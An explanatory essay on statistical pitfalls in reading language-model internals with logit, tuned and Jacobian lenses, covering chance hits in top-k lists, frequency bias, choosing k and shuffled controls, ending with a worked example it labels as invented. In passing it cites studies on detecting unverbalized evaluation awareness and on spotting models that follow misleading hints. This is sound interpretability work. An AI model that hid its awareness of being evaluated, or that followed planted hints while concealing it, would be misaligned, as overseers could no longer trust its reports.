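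A researcher can easily reach 20 acceptable words without noticing. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France", "French", "Europe" and "tourist" would all seem relevant. If the researcher decides what counts only after reading the lists, m includes every word that would have seemed relevant. With 500 such words, the expected number is 29.

The formula holds even if the lists are not independent, because averages add regardless of dependence. But neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so accidental hits tend to come in runs. Fewer prompts then have an accidental hit, but those that do may show the same word at eight layers in a row. Such a run may be a single accident even though it looks like a stable finding.

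### Why frequent tokens appear more often

Real lenses do not rank tokens at random. Let q_w be the share of top-k lists that contain token w. Each list has k places, so these shares add up to k and average k/V, but individual tokens can be far from that average. A token that appears in a fifth of all top-10 lists would appear in about 58 of the 288 lists above, compared with .057 if tokens were ranked at random.

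According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the ten most frequent tokens make up 23 to 25 per cent of English Wikipedia, and the thousand most frequent make up 60 to 65 per cent. A list of those ten tokens, used for every prompt, would therefore contain the next token of the text about a quarter of the time, compared with 0.02 per cent for ten random tokens. A lens tested on the next tokens of ordinary text should have to beat this fixed list.

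The same study grouped each layer's top tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia, again using the tuned lens and the openings of Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 per cent of these frequent tokens, and almost all of the first-layer top tokens from outside the hundred most frequent.

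The researchers interpret the early top-ranked tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered much context. Such guesses would make sense because, as *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) notes, the best prediction without any context gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency.

However, the guess could come from the lens instead of the model. If an early vector contained no usable information about the context, the tuned lens would minimise the average KL divergence by learning to output the average of the model's final distributions, in which frequent tokens rank highest. "The" would then come first even if the early layer did nothing to promote it.

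The two checks on the tuned lens described earlier are not equally convincing here. A lens that always output the average probabilities would pass the comparison of averages. The researchers also argue that a biased lens would favour frequent tokens at every layer, because training uses the same loss for every layer. But a lens needs to fall back on averages only where the vectors are uninformative, which is most likely in early layers.

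The retraining experiment is better evidence, because "the" stayed among the top-ranked tokens in the early layers despite its much lower weight in the training loss. A lens that had only learned each token's average probability should have ranked it much lower. However, the other frequent tokens kept their full weight. If their unembedding vectors resemble that of "the", training the lens to favour them could favour "the" as well. Reducing the weight of all ten tokens together would test this.

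With the logit lens, by contrast, the top token in early layers is usually not one of the thousand most frequent. The researchers attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers. A random ranking of a 50,000-token vocabulary would put such a token first about 98 per cent of the time. False positives therefore tend to be rare words with the logit lens and common words with the other lens, so a control is useful only if it uses the same lens as the main experiment.

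### A constant added to every readout

GPT-2's final normalisation ends by adding a fixed vector b to the rescaled state x. With u_w for the unembedding vector of token w:

logit of w = u_w · x + u_w · b

For a given token, the second term is the same at every layer and on every prompt. The model adds it only once, at the end, but the logit lens and the Jacobian lens add it to every middle-layer readout.

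*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a rank correlation of .78 between this constant and word frequency in GPT-2 Small. Removing b raised the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text from .14 to .83 in GPT-2 Small, but only from .14 to .17 in the largest GPT-2. The constant therefore matters much less in the larger model. Models whose final normalisation only rescales the vector don't have this constant, although they may store word frequency elsewhere.

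The informal GPT-2 test of the Jacobian lens mentioned earlier, which a self-described beginner posted on a forum in 2026, shows how the constant can affect ranks. The test used 60 prompts and recorded the rank of the model's final top-1 token. In GPT-2 Small, the constant correlated at .656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting it worsened the token's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 with the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the Jacobian lens. Much of the token's original logit lens score therefore came from a constant unrelated to the prompt, so a median rank of 43 could overstate how close the first layer was to the answer.

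Subtracting the constant did not help the Jacobian lens, which still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The tester then kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each averaged Jacobian. With this change the Jacobian lens appeared to do better at seven layers, but only because it printed nearly the same common tokens every time. Its top five places held only filler such as commas and spaces, and just nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts.

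The study tested only two models, with at most 355 million parameters each, so it is weak evidence about the Jacobian lens in larger models. The results also depended on the settings. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage when fitting the lens improved its typical median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though it still lost the comparison. The study's warnings about rank scores are more widely useful because they don't depend on which lens is better.

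### Other reasons for an irrelevant word to rank highly

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives (*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, 2026). He considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them, and asks for more data on how often it is wrong.

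One of Nanda's concerns is that a top-k list favours tokens whose logits vary more. Suppose all logits follow normal distributions with the same mean, but one token's standard deviation is 25 per cent larger than the others'. An ordinary token needs a logit about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean to enter the top 10 of 50,257. The more variable token needs only about 2.8 of its own standard deviations, so it enters about 12 times as often. A long unembedding vector can make a token's logit more variable, because the logit is an inner product with that vector. Nanda suggests that English words may have slightly longer vectors than their translations, which could exaggerate the role of English in a readout.

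A token can also rank highly because its vector resembles the top token's. Nanda considers the possibility that the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. A state that points towards "Paris" would then give "France" a high rank too, even if the model never computed the country. A simple check is to apply the output step to the unembedding vector of "Paris" itself. If "France" comes near the top, then finding "France" just below "Paris" in a readout is little evidence of an intermediate step.

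In a replication by Nanda's team on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate word changed the answers to two-fact questions somewhat, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained closely related pairs such as France and Paris. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate word worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, and similar vectors alone don't easily explain this difference.

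The prompt can also put a word on the list. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in their sentence-copying experiment with a control prompt that mentioned the topic without telling Claude to think about it. For categories and arithmetic, the mention alone brought the target to first place on most trials, and the instruction to think about the topic added only a little. Most of those hits are therefore not evidence that the model was following the instruction. But the target appeared less often when the prompt described the topic as irrelevant than when it only mentioned the topic, so instructions had some effect.

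### What a sweep over k rules out

A sweep repeats the analysis with several values of k. An informal 2026 follow-up to the work on CODI, the model that reasons in six vectors, used tuned lenses to measure how often the final answer appeared in the top k at each vector, for every k from 1 to 10. The answer appeared most often at the second and fourth vectors for every k.

This shows that the pattern does not depend on one convenient cut-off between 1 and 10. It provides less support than ten separate experiments would, because each list contains all the shorter ones, so any answer found at k = 3 also counts at every k from 4 to 10.

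A sweep over k can't show that the detected numbers are specific to the problem. If small numbers rank highly at the second and fourth vectors on every problem, the same peaks will appear at every k. Scoring each problem against the answers to other problems would test for this.

A sweep also doesn't detect a problem with the lens. In the same follow-up, "Therefore" generally entered the lists only after the third vector, but tuned lenses trained on the fifth vector alone, or on the first and fifth, also showed it at earlier vectors. The writer suggests that these lenses may have overfitted to peculiarities of their training vectors.

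Sweeping over k also does not protect against a wrong target. In an earlier post, the same writer looked for 10 as the answer to the problem about the growing team, although the correct total is 24. The model may have answered 10, or the label may be a mistake. Either way, a hit on 10, even at every value of k, would not show that the model had worked out the right answer.

### Choosing k and the rest of the search

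The formula for chance hits gives a starting point for choosing k. If a researcher will tolerate an average of e accidental hits per prompt:

k ≤ e V / (m n)

With e = .05, 20 acceptable words and 288 lists, the limit on k is .44, so even a top-1 readout is too lenient. With one word and ten lists, k can be as high as 251. Checking fewer words in fewer lists can therefore help more than shortening each list. But the limit assumes random ranking, so it is only a rough guide, and finding the real rate of false positives requires controls.

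Researchers should choose the targets, lens, layers, positions and k before looking at the test results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does much of this. It measures the Jacobian lens probability of fixed sets of evaluation-related tokens, and one version of its score subtracts the probability of a control set. It takes its range of layers from the earlier work on Claude, so its own labels could not influence that choice.

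Choosing the layer with the strongest result can produce an apparent effect where there is none. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tracked the ranks of six words, including "ambulance" and "emergency", over 28 layers. It compared 65 cases in which the model recognised a hazard with 79 in which it missed one, and selected the layers with the largest difference. If there were no real difference and the layers were independent, the largest of the 28 differences would still typically be almost 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers can avoid this bias by using some cases to choose the layer and others to measure the difference.

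Researchers also need a rule for when a word fragment counts as a hit. When Claude read about an opportunity for blackmail, the Jacobian lens listed "black" and "ext", because "blackmail" is not a single token. Counting "black" as a hit for "blackmail" would also count states related to the colour.

Filtering can make a short list reach further down the ranking than its length suggests. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies the unembedding to the directions its probes use and prints the top five tokens after removing those with non-alphabetic characters. It states the filter and the reason for it, which is good practice. But if a filter removes 40 of the first 45 tokens, the "top five" can reach down to 45th place. Printing each token's original rank would show readers how far down the list goes.

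Gurnee and colleagues removed words for a different reason. In a variant of their lens built for longer words and phrases, a few words kept appearing near the top where they seemed irrelevant. Deleting them worked well, but the researchers concede it is not a principled solution. Using separate text to choose which words to delete would at least prevent the test results from influencing the choice.

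### Controls for the hits that remain

One of two controls for estimating how many hits are accidental is to shuffle the prompts, as in the earlier measure of specificity. This keeps the word but changes the context, so it detects words that appear whatever the prompt. Shuffling removed nearly all the hits in the DeepSeek V3 equations.

The researcher can also search the original lists for frequency-matched words, which are unrelated words about as common as the target. This keeps the context and changes the word, so it shows how easily any word of that frequency gets onto the list. Shuffling is still needed, because a lens could rank all country names highly on every question about a capital while ranking other words of similar frequency far below.

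If the goal is to detect a hidden property of the model, the lens should also beat a method that uses only the text. In one informal 2026 audit, a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions that contained hints pointing to wrong answers. The auditor used two wordings of the hint to choose telltale words from the Jacobian lens, then tested them on three other wordings. The words scored .746 at telling whether the model had followed the hint, where guessing scores .5. A classifier based only on word counts in the text scored .690. The difference fell short of the margin the auditor had set in advance, so the test did not show that the lens was better than the text-only method.

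None of these controls can show that the model uses a word in the list. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) tested models that reason in up to six vectors by letting them use fewer. On two logic tasks, the average rank of the final answer stayed near 1 even with no vectors, so on these tasks a readable answer after the sixth vector is not evidence that the vectors helped produce it. On school mathematics, however, the rank improved as the model used more vectors.

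### A worked example

In an invented experiment, a researcher tests whether a 48-layer model represents a country before it gives the capital. Each of 40 prompts asks for the capital of the country where a landmark stands, with a different country each time. Using other prompts, the researcher chooses to apply the logit lens at the last position in layers 20 to 29, with k = 5. A prompt counts as a hit if the country's token is in the top k at any of the ten layers.

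| k | Country on its own prompt | Country on other prompts | Frequency-matched words | Average top-k mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% | .21 |
| 5 | 55% | 5% | 1% | .44 |
| 10 | 70% | 12% | 2% | .53 |
| 50 | 90% | 55% | 9% | .70 |
| 100 | 95% | 80% | 16% | .76 |

At the chosen k of 5, the country's name appears in the list for 22 of its 40 prompts (55 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 40 to 69 per cent), but for only 5 per cent of other prompts. A top-1 readout would have missed most of these hits. At k = 100, the hit rate is higher, but a country's name appears almost as often for the wrong prompts as for its own. Comparison with the frequency-matched words doesn't reveal this problem, because they are not country names.

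The difference between a country's own prompts and the others is largest at k = 10, where it reaches 58 percentage points. The researcher still reports k = 5 as the main result, because switching to 10 after seeing the table would favour the hypothesis. Alongside it, the researcher reports the full sweep over k and the top-5 mass, which is .44, so more than half of the probability is on tokens outside the top five.

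The researcher then reads the lists and notices a mistake in the design. Five of the countries share a name with their capital, as Mexico does with Mexico City, so the country's token may just be the start of the answer. Four of the hits come from these prompts. Leaving them out gives 18 hits on 35 prompts, or 51 per cent, and the researcher reports both figures.

To test whether the model uses the country, the researcher swaps its direction for another country's at layers 20 to 29 on the 18 remaining prompts. The model then gives the other country's capital on 11 of them. Swapping the two capitals' directions at the same layers produces the other capital on only three prompts, and swapping two random directions never does. If the country swap worked only because the vectors for countries and capitals are similar, the capital swap should have worked at least as well. This is good evidence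 that the model uses the country on some of these prompts. It doesn't show that the model fails to use the country on the 17 prompts without a hit, because the country may be present there in a form the lens can't read.

### When the top token is enough

A top-1 readout is enough if the claim concerns only first place. For early exit, a researcher only needs to know whether the top token already matches the final one. A top-1 readout is also enough if the target ranks first at a layer and position chosen in advance, as the intermediate values did at two of CODI's vectors. A longer list would then add little except more chances for accidental hits.

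When there are only a few possible answers, comparing their tokens directly may be better than using a longer list. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines models that judge news stories by answering A or B. It measures confidence both from the top token in the whole vocabulary and from the two letters alone. The two measures agreed closely on the large effects but could differ on the direction of a small one, so the study makes no claim about it. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word, so a top-1 readout gave little information about the choice between A and B.

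Even a top-1 result needs a shuffled control if the search covers many layers and positions. A word's absence from first place is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.
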